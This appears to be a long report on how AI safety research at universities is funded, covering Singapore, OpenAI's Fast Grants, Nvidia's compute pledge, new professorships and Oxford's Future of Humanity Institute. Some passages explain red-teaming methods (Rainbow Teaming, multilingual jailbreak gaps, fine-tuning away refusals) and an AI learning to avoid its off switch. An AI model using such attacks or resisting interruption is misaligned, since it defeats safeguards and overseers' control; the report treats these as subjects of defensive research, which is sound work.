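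The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists six of its research projects as relevant to the institute, three at Nanyang, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. Their subjects include hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up), biased or toxic images, and ways to check that a computer has done a calculation correctly even if its owner is dishonest. The last is an older problem in computer security that the center now lists as useful for language models. Most of the six projects deal with malfunction and misuse, and none is mainly about loss of control.

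### Tests in many languages

Singapore's most distinctive contribution is testing AI systems in languages other than English. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Malay or Tamil. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its counterparts abroad have tested AI agents in several languages using Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing tool. The institute also worked with Japan's institute to translate safety tests written for local conditions, according to its *About Us*.

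A joint study with the Canadian AI Safety Institute examined the judges in such tests. Testers often have thousands of answers to grade, so they use a second language model as the judge. If the judge is weaker in one language, it can make an unsafe model look safe. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Malay. If the judge catches nine-tenths of the harmful answers in English but only half in Malay, and never flags a harmless one, the measured rates will be 9 percent in English and 5 percent in Malay. The model will wrongly seem safer in Malay. Testers need to check whether the judge is equally accurate in each language before they compare languages.

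Singapore worked with South Korea's institute to test whether AI agents leak private data during routine tasks. For example, an agent booking a trip might give the hotel more of the user's personal details than the booking requires. The institute's overview describes these exercises but doesn't give the models' scores.

IMDA now leads the institute and handles policy and relations with other governments, while the Digital Trust Centre does the technical work. The institute has also begun to study emotional dependence on AI and the habit of letting AI do one's thinking. This work is useful, and much of it would be hard for a single professor to organize, but it is closer to the work of a public testing laboratory than to the alignment research Britain is funding.

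Unlike the British and Singaporean arrangements, the China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions. It introduced itself to foreign audiences around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, and government research institutes and laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. It serves largely as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes and gives Chinese experts a common name in international discussions. The universities do their research in their own departments and institutes with their own funding, so little of it would be lost if the association disappeared. Membership shows that a university has a voice in the subject, but it does not mean that the association has paid for any new posts there.

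### When a minister or a budget changes

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who launched the Alignment Project, moved to another ministry in September 2025, a few days before applications closed. The fund nearly doubled in size over the following months. A fund with many backers is fairly safe from a change of minister, since one politician's departure does not affect what OpenAI or Schmidt Sciences has promised.

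The government dropped the next round, which was vulnerable because cutting it didn't require closing anything or dismissing anyone. The institute only had to change a notice on its website. Nobody knows which teams would have won in 2026, so those teams can hardly protest. The existing teams will feel the effect later, since most of the grants should end by early 2028. The five researchers in Tübingen will then need other funding.

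Singapore's center would be harder to close without attracting attention, because its director, research staff, students and partners in other governments would notice. It also has time to train people. According to Nanyang Technological University, one student held a center scholarship from 2022 to 2026, about twice as long as the longest grant that the British fund recommends.

A single budget decision could affect everything at once. The five years of funding end on September 30, 2027, and neither funder appears to have announced a renewal. Singapore will most likely still want a safety institute, if only because it takes part in an international network of them, but not necessarily at this laboratory. IMDA gave the title to Nanyang and could give it to another university or do the testing itself.

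Singapore's design probably has a more lasting effect, because a laboratory with trained staff can find a new sponsor or a new purpose, as this one did in 2024, though the new purpose may not be safety. Britain's design has produced more research on loss of control, and it let economists and physicists try the subject at little risk. The British fund could have kept some of that breadth and lasted longer by spending the same £27 million on 12 groups, each receiving £450,000 a year for five years. That would have been enough for each group to support several PhD students until they finished.

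## Company money: OpenAI's grants and Nvidia's computing time

Companies support university AI safety research with cash and computing time. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million through its Superalignment Fast Grants, and five months later it dissolved the team behind them. It seems to have honored the grants, but it never opened a second round. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years to researchers in Britain. Researchers can't use computing time to pay salaries, and one of the main recipients is a laboratory that the British government set up to make AI cheaper and easier to use.

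### The terms of the Fast Grants

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI argued in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that training a model on people's ratings of its answers may stop working once the answers are too complex for people to judge. For example, nobody could reliably check a million lines of very complicated code for hidden dangers.

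OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. The projects could last one to two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a University of Technology Sydney notice to its researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for a stipend and half for computing and research. The $75,000 stipend was about 2.6 times the minimum that one Austin college now pays its doctoral research assistants, but the student would need other support after the year ended. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the February 18, 2024, deadline.

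OpenAI ran the program with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

The first research area on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalization. People will be weak supervisors of a superhuman model, so OpenAI wanted to know what a strong model learns from a weak teacher. Researchers can study this with two existing models. They train a large model on a small model's answers, mistakes included, and see whether the large model copies the mistakes or does better than its teacher. A common measure is the share of the gap that the student closes,

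(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 80 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has closed two-thirds of the gap. The weakness of such experiments is that a small model's mistakes may be unlike the ones people would make in judging a superhuman system.

OpenAI also wanted work on interpretability, which might lead to a lie detector for AI, and on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. It welcomed proposals on honesty, testing, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Nearly all of these topics concern advanced AI, unlike most of the projects NSF had chosen two months earlier.

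OpenAI does not appear to have published the names or number of recipients. At the stated sizes, $10 million could have paid for 5 to 100 grants. The acceptance rate was below 2 percent, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), so there were more than 50 applications for every award. If the average award was $200,000, OpenAI made 50 awards and received over 2,500 applications. The Alignment Project accepted a much larger share of its applications, about 7.5 percent.

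### After OpenAI dissolved the team

OpenAI credited 18 people with the announcement, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team. Both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023.

The grants continued without the team. On September 18, 2024, the University of Virginia announced that Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science, had won one and would "soon undertake" his project, according to *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024). Oxford's engineering department announced an award on November 13, six months after the team ended.

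OpenAI therefore did not cancel everything when it dissolved the team. It probably paid every grant in full, though neither OpenAI nor Schmidt seems to have published any accounts. If OpenAI had withheld promised money from dozens of researchers, some would probably have complained publicly, and none appears to have done so. A two-year grant that began in the fall of 2024 would have ended in the fall of 2026.

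The program's effect on research is difficult to trace without a list of recipients. Meng's best-known work on alignment is SimPO, a training method that he developed with Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen of Princeton. They released it in May 2024, four months before Virginia announced the grant, so the grant probably deserves no credit for it. SimPO starts from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It gives each answer the score

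(β / length) × log(probability that the model writes this answer),

where β is a constant, and trains the model until the preferred answers score higher by a set margin. Dividing by length discourages the model from winning with longer answers. An earlier method also needed a second, frozen copy of the model for comparison, so SimPO saves memory and computing. But it still depends on people knowing which answer is better, which is the assumption that OpenAI wanted its grantees to do without.

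OpenAI's next large program for universities, NextGenAI, supported AI-assisted research in general rather than safety specifically. It offered $50 million in grants, computing and access to OpenAI's models. Its 15 founding academic partners included Harvard, Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research*. In 2026 OpenAI returned to funding outside safety research with £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, but it left the choice of projects to others. That sum was quite possibly more than OpenAI's own share of the Fast Grants.

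### Nvidia's pledge and how to value it

Nvidia announced its pledge on October 14, 2026, as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported. According to Nvidia, British researchers will receive $50 million of computing time a year for five years, all of it for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most will go to the wider British research community. An unstated proportion will go to three named recipients:

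- the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which Oxford leads with University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London
- the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), which UCL leads with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh
- Imperial College London, for safety engineering and robotics

A week later, Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in the college's student newspaper.

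Nvidia pledged computing time instead of money. It will pay British cloud companies that run its chips, and researchers will use the chips remotely. When it announced the gift, Nvidia had not chosen those companies or agreed on commercial terms with them. It also warned investors, in the usual legal notice, that the value, timing and delivery of the computing could differ from its expectations.

The value of such a gift depends on the price that the donor puts on it, and Nvidia has not published one. The British government has provided a useful comparison. In UK government's *New backing for open source AI builders*, it valued 160,000 GPU-hours at over £500,000. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that do most AI computing, so the government's price was at least £3.13, or about $4.17 at $1.33 to the pound. The same $50 million buys very different amounts at different prices:

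| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours a year | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 25 million | 2,850 |
| $4.17 (the government's price) | 12 million | 1,370 |
| $8.00 | 6.25 million | 710 |

It would be easier to hold Nvidia to a promise of GPU-hours on a stated type of chip than to a promise of dollars. If the cloud companies charge Nvidia's program more than ordinary customers, researchers will get less computing time than the dollar figure suggests. Falling cloud prices would help researchers, provided the program's prices fall too.

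The gift also costs Nvidia less than its face value, because the cloud companies are its customers. If they spend half of Nvidia's money on additional Nvidia chips, and Nvidia keeps 70 cents of every dollar after production costs, it gets back $17.5 million of each year's $50 million. The gift then costs it $32.5 million a year. The computing is just as useful to researchers, but Nvidia is partly paying to enlarge its own market.

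### What computing time cannot pay for

Cloud computing saves a university the cost of buying, housing and powering machines, but it can't be used to pay a professor, postdoc or doctoral student, so it creates no posts. Company cash can fund posts, as Google's contribution to a chair at the University of Toronto did.

BOLD's own recruitment gives an idea of the proportions. The lab was seeking up to 12 fellows at salaries of up to £84,663, with full academic freedom, according to ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026). All 12 would cost at most

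12 × £84,663 = £1.02 million a year

before pension and other employer costs. That is less than 3 percent of Nvidia's yearly pledge, and the pledge can't cover a pound of it.

How much of the gift researchers can use therefore depends on money from other sources. Suppose a researcher who trains and tests agents keeps seven chips busy all year. At the government's price, Nvidia's gift would supply enough computing time for about 195 such researchers. At £65,000 each, including benefits, their employers would have to pay about £12.7 million a year. Nvidia has not offered to help with these costs or said whether researchers can carry unused time into the next year. Like AI Forge, the gift favors groups that already have staff.

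### Whether BOLD does safety research

The government created BOLD and SOFAIR in June 2026, four months before Nvidia's pledge. It offered them up to £60 million over six years, with £2 million per lab set aside for at least ten doctoral students. In UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, it described the purpose as making AI cheaper to run, more dependable and easier to adopt. The original plan, in DSIT's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, had been a single lab with up to £40 million. (DSIT is the British ministry for science and technology.)

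BOLD's share is £30 million, Ntumba reported in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*. That averages £5 million a year, but only about £8 million was guaranteed at the start. The rest depended on an assessment in autumn 2026, according to UKSG's *UKRI launches two AI research labs with £60 million investment*. The lab brings together five existing research groups, so most of its senior people already had university jobs.

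Open-ended learning, the subject in the lab's name, means building systems that keep finding new problems and learning from them, without a fixed list of tasks. It could make AI more capable but also harder to predict, because a system that invents its own tasks may learn things its developers never planned. Research is needed on how to keep such systems within limits, but a lab can work on open-ended learning for years without studying that problem.

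The methods can also be used directly for safety. Jakob Foerster of Oxford, who directs BOLD, and Tim Rocktäschel of UCL, another of its leaders, both worked on Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method for finding prompts that make a language model misbehave. The method keeps a grid of prompts, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. It repeatedly takes a prompt from the grid, has a language model alter it, and keeps the new version if it works better than the one already in its square. Because every square needs its own prompt, the search finds many different weaknesses instead of many versions of one. Developers can then train the model to resist these prompts.

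So BOLD's leaders have done some safety research, but the lab's stated program is mostly about other things. In June Foerster said BOLD would look for new kinds of AI that use fewer resources, are more open and suit people's needs better. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* mentions systems that can "operate safely and effectively in the real world", an aim almost any robotics lab could share. Foerster didn't put safety first until Nvidia's pledge in October, when he said it could no longer be an afterthought. BOLD is best described as a general AI lab that will now have a reason to do more safety work.

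SOFAIR is less closely related to the purpose of the gift. Its goal is to develop new open-source AI designs that run on widely available hardware, which could make models easier for outsiders to examine but also easier for anyone to misuse. Imperial's planned work on safety engineering fits that purpose better, although much of it will probably concern malfunctioning robots.

### Checking how researchers use the chips

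Nvidia has promised to dedicate all of the computing to agent safety and security. It has not said who will choose the projects or who will check them. A cloud company's records can show how many chips each account used, but not why. The same training run might be part of a study of how agents escape their sandboxes or an effort to make better agents.

BOLD intends to publish its software and work openly, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*. If Nvidia or the universities also published how many GPU-hours each project received, anyone could compare those figures with the lab's published work. Suppose BOLD used a million GPU-hours in a year and its safety papers accounted for 300,000. Failed experiments and unfinished projects would explain part of the other 700,000, and outsiders could ask about the rest.

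Even a perfect list would not show whether Nvidia's gift increased the amount of safety research. BOLD also has access to public computing, and the government valued the labs' access at tens of millions of pounds. If the lab moved a safety experiment it had already planned from a public computer to Nvidia's, it could use the public computer for general research instead. All of Nvidia's computing would go to safety, as promised, but the amount of safety research would stay the same. To detect this, a reviewer would have to compare the lab's total safety work before and after the gift.

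### Whether the money steers the research

People usually worry that company money will lead professors to choose questions the company likes and avoid findings that could hurt it. OpenAI did shape the questions in the Fast Grants. The first item on its list was an approach its own team was promoting, and OpenAI believed that superintelligence could arrive within ten years and that alignment was solvable. Scholars who thought nobody should build such systems had little to apply for. But OpenAI also invited ideas beyond its list, and nobody seems to have shown that it interfered with a recipient's results. It did more obvious damage by losing interest, because researchers who had entered the field for this money could not apply again.

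Nvidia has a more direct commercial interest. The work it plans to support includes research with OpenShell, its software for running agents securely, and Sentry, one of its reference designs. Independent researchers may find flaws in these products, which would help everyone who uses them, but the researchers will also be improving the products for Nvidia and learning to rely on them. The pledge covers secure agents, the security of open models and defenses against real threats. It doesn't mention research on limiting the computing power available to dangerous projects, which could reduce Nvidia's sales if governments acted on it.

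The size of the gift adds to the pressure. Even a tenth of it would be worth about £3.75 million a year to BOLD, three-quarters of the lab's average government funding. Nvidia had already supported the teams behind BOLD with grants, computing and engineers. The lab's other partners give it some protection. They include Nvidia's competitor AMD, which has signed a memorandum with BOLD and is exploring what it can provide.

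Academics who accept such gifts reply that they can't study large models without large computers. The arithmetic supports them when the research involves training. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed to train a language model at six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that is

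6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ calculations.

If each chip performs a realistic 400 trillion calculations per second, the run takes about 408,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.7 million at the government's price. That is slightly more than Aaronson's entire three-year grant in Austin, and the model is still much smaller than the largest ones. Nvidia's gift could cover about 29 such runs a year.

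The argument is weaker for other kinds of safety research. Examining or testing an open-weight model takes far less computing than training one, and more chips don't give researchers access to the inside of a company's closed model. British academics also have a free alternative, a group of public computers called the AI Research Resource. The UK government (2026) says it has committed over £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030. One of the machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, also runs on Nvidia chips, but researchers who use it don't need Nvidia's approval for their projects.

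## New professorships at Toronto, Johns Hopkins and Harvard

The University of Toronto, Johns Hopkins University and Harvard University have announced appointments connected with AI safety since 2024. Toronto gave new titles to three professors it already employed, and it also has a well-funded chair in AI that appears to be vacant. Johns Hopkins recruited two senior scholars from other universities for a new school in Washington. Harvard hired Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who had recently been a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for his first faculty job.

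Universities announce all of these as appointments, but their effects differ. A new post adds a salary the university did not pay before. A move takes a researcher from one university to another. A title changes what a current employee's job is called, sometimes with money or time freed for research.

### The Schwartz Reisman Institute turns toward safety

Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society studies the ethical and social effects of AI and other new technologies. It began with a 2019 gift of C$100 million from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, which also helped pay for a building complex. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, directed the institute from 2019 to 2023, according to Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield*, and held its chair until June 2024.

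Three people then took over her two roles. David Lie, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, became director for four years from July 1, 2024. Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, both associate professors of computer science, became Schwartz Reisman Chairs for five years, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Lie's term should end in mid-2028, and the other two terms about a year later.

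None of these was a new post. All three men were already Toronto professors, and Lie had been a research lead at the institute. Hadfield left for Johns Hopkins that summer.

The institute's priorities changed. Lie said he wanted the institute and the university to be "the primary places in Canada – and perhaps in the world" for AI safety research. Hadfield had also worked on alignment, but mostly through law and social norms, while her successors are technical researchers. The donors had given the money for technology and society in general, so the university could change the institute's focus without finding a new donor. The next director could change it again just as easily. A change in the university's leadership is a smaller worry for now, since Melanie Woodin, who welcomed the appointments as a dean, has since become Toronto's president.

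Lie is best known for his work on trusted execution, a way of building processors so that a program can run safely on a computer whose owner might be dishonest. The processor keeps the program and its data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the chip. It can also sign a record of which program ran, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The encryption could protect an AI model's parameters from thieves, and the signed record could let a regulator confirm that a company is running the same model it submitted for testing. The signature proves only which program ran, so a badly behaved model would also get a valid one.

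Grosse uses what researchers know about deep learning to make AI systems safer. Duvenaud tests models for dangerous capabilities and studies how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

In 2024, Grosse and Duvenaud were also working at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The university did not say how they divided their time. Those jobs may let them study closed models from the inside. But Duvenaud hoped the institute would become a credible adviser to governments on AI, and some of that advice would concern his other employer. Grosse argued that academics can ask more fundamental questions, including ones that are not on a company's critical path. Professors need enough time away from the company to do that.

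### The Hinton chair

The University of Toronto has put much more money into a professorship with no stated connection to safety. On December 3, 2025, it announced the Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence, named after Geoffrey Hinton. Google gave C$10 million and the university matched it, according to BetaKit's *University of Toronto establishes AI research chair*.

Part of the C$20 million is an endowment for the holder, and the rest is additional money for research, according to University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*. Hemmadi (2025), in *Google gives University of Toronto $10M for new AI role*, described the whole sum as the budget of a scientific group. The university does not appear to have published how it will divide the money. If it endowed all of it at a payout rate of 4.5 percent, the chair would have

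C$20,000,000 × 0.045 = C$900,000 a year

indefinitely. If it endowed half and spent the other half evenly over ten years, the holder would have C$1.45 million a year for the first decade and C$450,000 a year after that. The larger figure is about US$1 million, roughly what the two safety groups at Austin have between them.

The University of Toronto does not appear to have named anyone to the Hinton chair yet. In August 2026, the university's *‘Canada’s innovation advantage’* announced six outside recruits, including the computer scientist Tanya Berger-Wolf, but all six came through a federal program that funds its own research chairs.

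Neither Google nor the university has said that the chair is for safety research, though its holder may work on safety. Google's *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto* describes the chair's purpose as "curiosity-driven, fundamental research", and the university expects it to lead to new companies and to applications in medicine and engineering. The chair honors Hinton's earlier work on neural networks, although a safety chair would have been a natural way to honor his public warnings about AI.

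A broad chair lets the university recruit the best person available, and a chair tied to the safety problems of 2025 might not fit the field by 2055. A safety researcher could still win the broad chair. But Toronto's longest-lasting funding for AI research is not committed to safety, and the two chairs it gave to safety researchers expire in 2029.

### The new school at Johns Hopkins

The School of Government and Policy is the tenth academic division of Johns Hopkins, according to Hopkins at Home's *Dean's Notebook*. It is in Washington, D.C., although most of the university is in Baltimore. The school covers public policy in general, including AI.

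Johns Hopkins planned in 2023 to hire a first group of 35 full-time faculty and to offer master's degrees and doctorates by fall 2026, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2023) reported. It has since appointed William Howell, from the University of Chicago, as dean, according to Isaacson, Miller's *Johns Hopkins University, Founding Dean of the School of Government and Policy*. A faculty advertisement on Academic Jobs repeated the target of 35 and mentioned tenured and tenure-track hiring, so the university probably guarantees these posts. It is unclear how many of the 35 have arrived or whether the degrees started on time.

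Hadfield was an early recruit. Hadfield (2024) announced that she would join both the new school and the computer science department on July 1, 2024. *Bio* gives her title as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance. She soon helped to recruit others. In *Jobs for Senior Faculty Members at new School of Government and Policy*, she invited applications by February 2025 from senior scholars in fields including political science, economics, law, sociology and history, but did not list AI among the examples.

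Hadfield may not have given up her Toronto posts when she moved. Schmidt Sciences' undated *Gillian Hadfield* describes her as on leave from her professorships of law and strategic management there. Universities usually keep a post open for someone on leave, so Toronto may have been unable to hire a permanent successor.

The second senior recruit is Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI. He accepted an offer to move from the Australian National University (ANU) to Johns Hopkins in fall 2026, according to Leiter Reports' *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy* (2026). According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he had been a professor at ANU since 2020 and had led a university-wide project there on machine intelligence.

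Hadfield and Lazar have both worked part-time for Google as visiting researchers, Lazar for one day a week over six months in 2025. These ties are much looser than a job at Anthropic, but both professors study how governments should control companies like Google.

### Private regulators for AI

Hadfield's group at Johns Hopkins includes computer scientists, cognitive scientists and legal scholars. It develops ways to train AI systems to be what she calls "normatively competent". Such systems could recognize and follow the rules of the community in which they operate. A fixed list of rules would be simpler to build, but it would fail if the rules changed or the system was used in a community with different rules.

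She has also worked on how governments make rules for AI. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that most people in the field concentrate on what the rules should be and neglect the legal infrastructure needed to produce and apply them. Her examples include a register of the most advanced models and a register of autonomous agents. The latter could link each agent to a person or company, so that someone harmed by an agent would know whom to sue.

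Her third example is a regulatory market, in which private regulators compete to oversee AI companies and the government regulates the regulators. The government might set a maximum level of risk, license several firms to enforce it, and require every AI developer to hire one of them. Private firms can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law, and they can pay the salaries that technical experts expect.

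The weakness is that a developer would rather hire a lenient regulator than a strict one. Suppose a regulator could earn an additional $2 million by going easy on its clients, and would lose $20 million if the government found out and took away its license. If p is the chance that the government finds out, leniency is a bad bet only when

p × $20 million > $2 million,

which means a chance of more than 10 percent. To catch one lenient regulator in ten, the government would need technical experts of its own, and the shortage of such experts is one of the reasons for using private regulators. The scheme may still help, since checking a few regulators is probably easier than checking every developer directly.

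### A three-week fellowship and a planned initiative

Hadfield and Lazar also lead a fellowship on governing AGI. Ogar (2026), in *Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy (SGP) AI Fellowship Program 2026*, lists Nicholas Caputo as the third leader and calls all three professors. The school invited applications for a course of 14 working days in Washington, from September 8 to 25, 2026. It offered to pay for travel, accommodation and meals.

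The course was for people early in their careers, typically within eight years of their first degree, who already knew something about advanced AI or its governance. They would attend lectures and seminars, meet guests from AI companies and government, and finish with group projects, such as a model law on AI systems that improve themselves or new tests of what language models can do.

The fellowship may well have taken place, but no fellows' names or projects appear to be public. It is a short course and creates no research posts. It would mainly produce a network of people who later work on AI in different parts of government and industry.

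The school's planned initiative, Governing the AI Transition, is less advanced. The same professors would presumably lead it, but Johns Hopkins does not appear to have published a budget, an opening date or a number of posts. For now, the school's work on AI governance is mainly the work of these professors. Hadfield and Lazar would keep their jobs even if the initiative never opened. They and Caputo would be about 9 percent of a faculty of 35, enough to form a small group but not to set the school's direction.

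### A safety researcher at a policy school

Casper joined the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school, in summer 2026. He was one of two AI and policy professors hired under a ten-year plan, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead*. The school lists him as an assistant professor of public policy and an affiliate of Harvard's engineering school. Assistant professorships at American research universities are usually tenure-track. If this one is, he will probably face a tenure review in the early 2030s.

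This was Casper's first faculty post. In April 2025 he was still a doctoral student in MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, with a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). He had previously worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and during his doctorate he was a research resident at the UK AI Security Institute. Donors and the UK government therefore paid for some of his training before Harvard hired him.

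Some of Casper's research is about safeguards for open-weight models. A developer can train a model to refuse to help build a biological weapon. If the model is closed, users can reach it only through the company, which can keep the refusal in place. But anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. A fairly small amount of training may remove the refusal, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model.

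Casper wants to make safeguards "run deep", according to *Stephen Casper (Cas)* from MATS, a program in which new AI safety researchers work with a mentor. One way is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and computing power. But filtering may also remove useful biology, and an attacker who already has the right document can paste it into a prompt.

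Casper also studies AI incidents and looks for technical loopholes in laws, according to MATS's *Stephen Casper*. Suppose a law applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. One company uses 6 × 10²⁵ calculations and publishes the result, and a second company trains it further with another 5 × 10²⁵. The finished model took

6 × 10²⁵ + 5 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ calculations,

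but neither company crossed the threshold. Lawmakers have to decide whose calculations count. A lawyer who has never trained a model may not notice that there is anything to decide.

This is probably much of his appeal to a policy school. According to Casper's project description for MATS, governments are looking to machine learning researchers for help working out what reasonable safety measures are. Few computer scientists have spent as much time on such questions. He has also written for the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on AI risks and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio. He was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities for the field.

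Jeremy Weinstein, the Kennedy School's dean, has said the school is hiring people like Casper because he expects AI to affect every area of policy and wants the school to supply public institutions with people who understand the technology. The school will offer a concentration in technology policy for its master's students and may add a full degree. Casper will teach methods courses and electives on AI governance.

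Safety is only part of this plan. In the spring of 2026 the school offered a course on AI and national security taught by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser. In another course, Weinstein and the computer scientist Sharad Goel had students build voice simulators for training emergency call takers. The students learned how governments can use AI, and Casper can teach them how AI fails and how the law can respond. At least one student, Jacob Gordon, was already hoping to start an AI safety nonprofit.

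Casper has never worked for a big technology company and never will, according to his Harvard profile. He also hasn't signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize a company. He may find it harder than Grosse and Duvenaud to study a developer's closed models, but he is freer to criticize the developer.

### What counts as growth

These announcements cover seven positions, but only one clearly gave the field another professor.

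| Position | What changed | Stated term | Safety professors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Lie, Toronto | New title | 4 years | 0 |
| Roger Grosse, Toronto | New title | 5 years | 0 |
| David Duvenaud, Toronto | New title | 5 years | 0 |
| Hinton chair, Toronto | New money, no holder named | Partly endowed | 0 so far |
| Gillian Hadfield, Johns Hopkins | Move from Toronto | None | 0 |
| Seth Lazar, Johns Hopkins | Move from Australia | None | 0 |
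| Stephen Casper, Harvard | First faculty post | None | 1 |

The true number could be a little higher, because Caputo may also hold a new post and Harvard's other AI and policy hire may work on safety.

Even Casper had already been working in the field. Without the Harvard job, he would probably have continued his research at an institute or a nonprofit. At Harvard, he doesn't have to raise money for his own salary every two or three years, and he has the chance to teach hundreds of future officials. Cambridge has also created new posts.

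When a professor changes universities, the field gains a researcher only if the old university hires another one in the same field. If the Australian National University replaces Lazar with a specialist in ancient philosophy rather than another philosopher of AI, the field gains nobody, although Lazar may have more influence in Washington than he had in Canberra. Universities seldom decide whom to hire when they announce a departure, so nobody can tell at the time whether a move will lead to growth.

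Johns Hopkins gained posts, and it may fill them again when Hadfield and Lazar leave. But a dean can often give a vacant post to a different subject. Hadfield's title includes the word "alignment", which makes this somewhat less likely for that post, though the university could drop the word for the next holder.

Titles mostly affect how people spend their time. Toronto has not said whether its two chairs reduce their holders' teaching. Suppose each holder teaches one course fewer a year, and a course takes 150 hours. Over five years the two chairs would free

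2 × 5 × 150 = 1,500 hours,

or about nine months of full-time work. That is useful but small compared with a new professorship that may last 30 years.

Doctoral students could make a bigger difference. If a professor takes one more safety student each year because of the title, five more people enter the field over a five-year term. This effect is probably weakest for Grosse and Duvenaud, who already worked on safety and would have recruited such students anyway. It could be stronger for Lie, because his students might otherwise have worked on phone and cloud security. A professor can also bring people into a field without a new title, as the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman did by founding an institute outside the university.

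A tenured professor can switch from AI safety to another subject, so a university that wants the work to continue has to hire people who are likely to stay in the field and replace them with other AI safety researchers when they retire.

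## Oxford and Cambridge: one center closed, another given new posts

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was one of the first university centers to work on AI safety. It studied existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Its main donor had given it more money than it could spend, but the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, barred it from hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and Oxford closed the institute on April 16, 2024.

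While Oxford closed its center, Cambridge moved its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two sister centers into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which has since hired six assistant professors who teach. Only some of the six work on subjects close to AI safety, and two of the posts appear to have started with just four years of funding.

### From a three-year project to 40 staff

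The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Oxford institute in 2005 with a grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and a major donor to the university. The grant was enough for a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, later wrote the institute's final report. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the Oxford Martin School, which Martin had financed, provided about £2.5 million between 2005 and 2016, or 60 percent of the institute's funding. The total was therefore about

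£2,500,000 / 0.6 = £4.2 million,

or roughly £380,000 a year. Staff sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills, such as a study of risk models for the insurance company Amlin.

Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than people, attracted much larger donors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended awards to the institute of up to £13.4 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute*). That is about £4.5 million a year, nearly 12 times the earlier average. Just before the pandemic the institute had around 40 staff.

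Some of its research was technical. An AI system that learns by trial and error may come to avoid its off switch, because every interruption reduces its reward. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of the institute and Laurent Orseau worked out how a learning algorithm could ignore interruptions when estimating which actions work best, so that it doesn't learn to avoid them. Owain Evans and two younger researchers helped create a widely used test of whether language models give truthful answers. Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, also worked at the institute.

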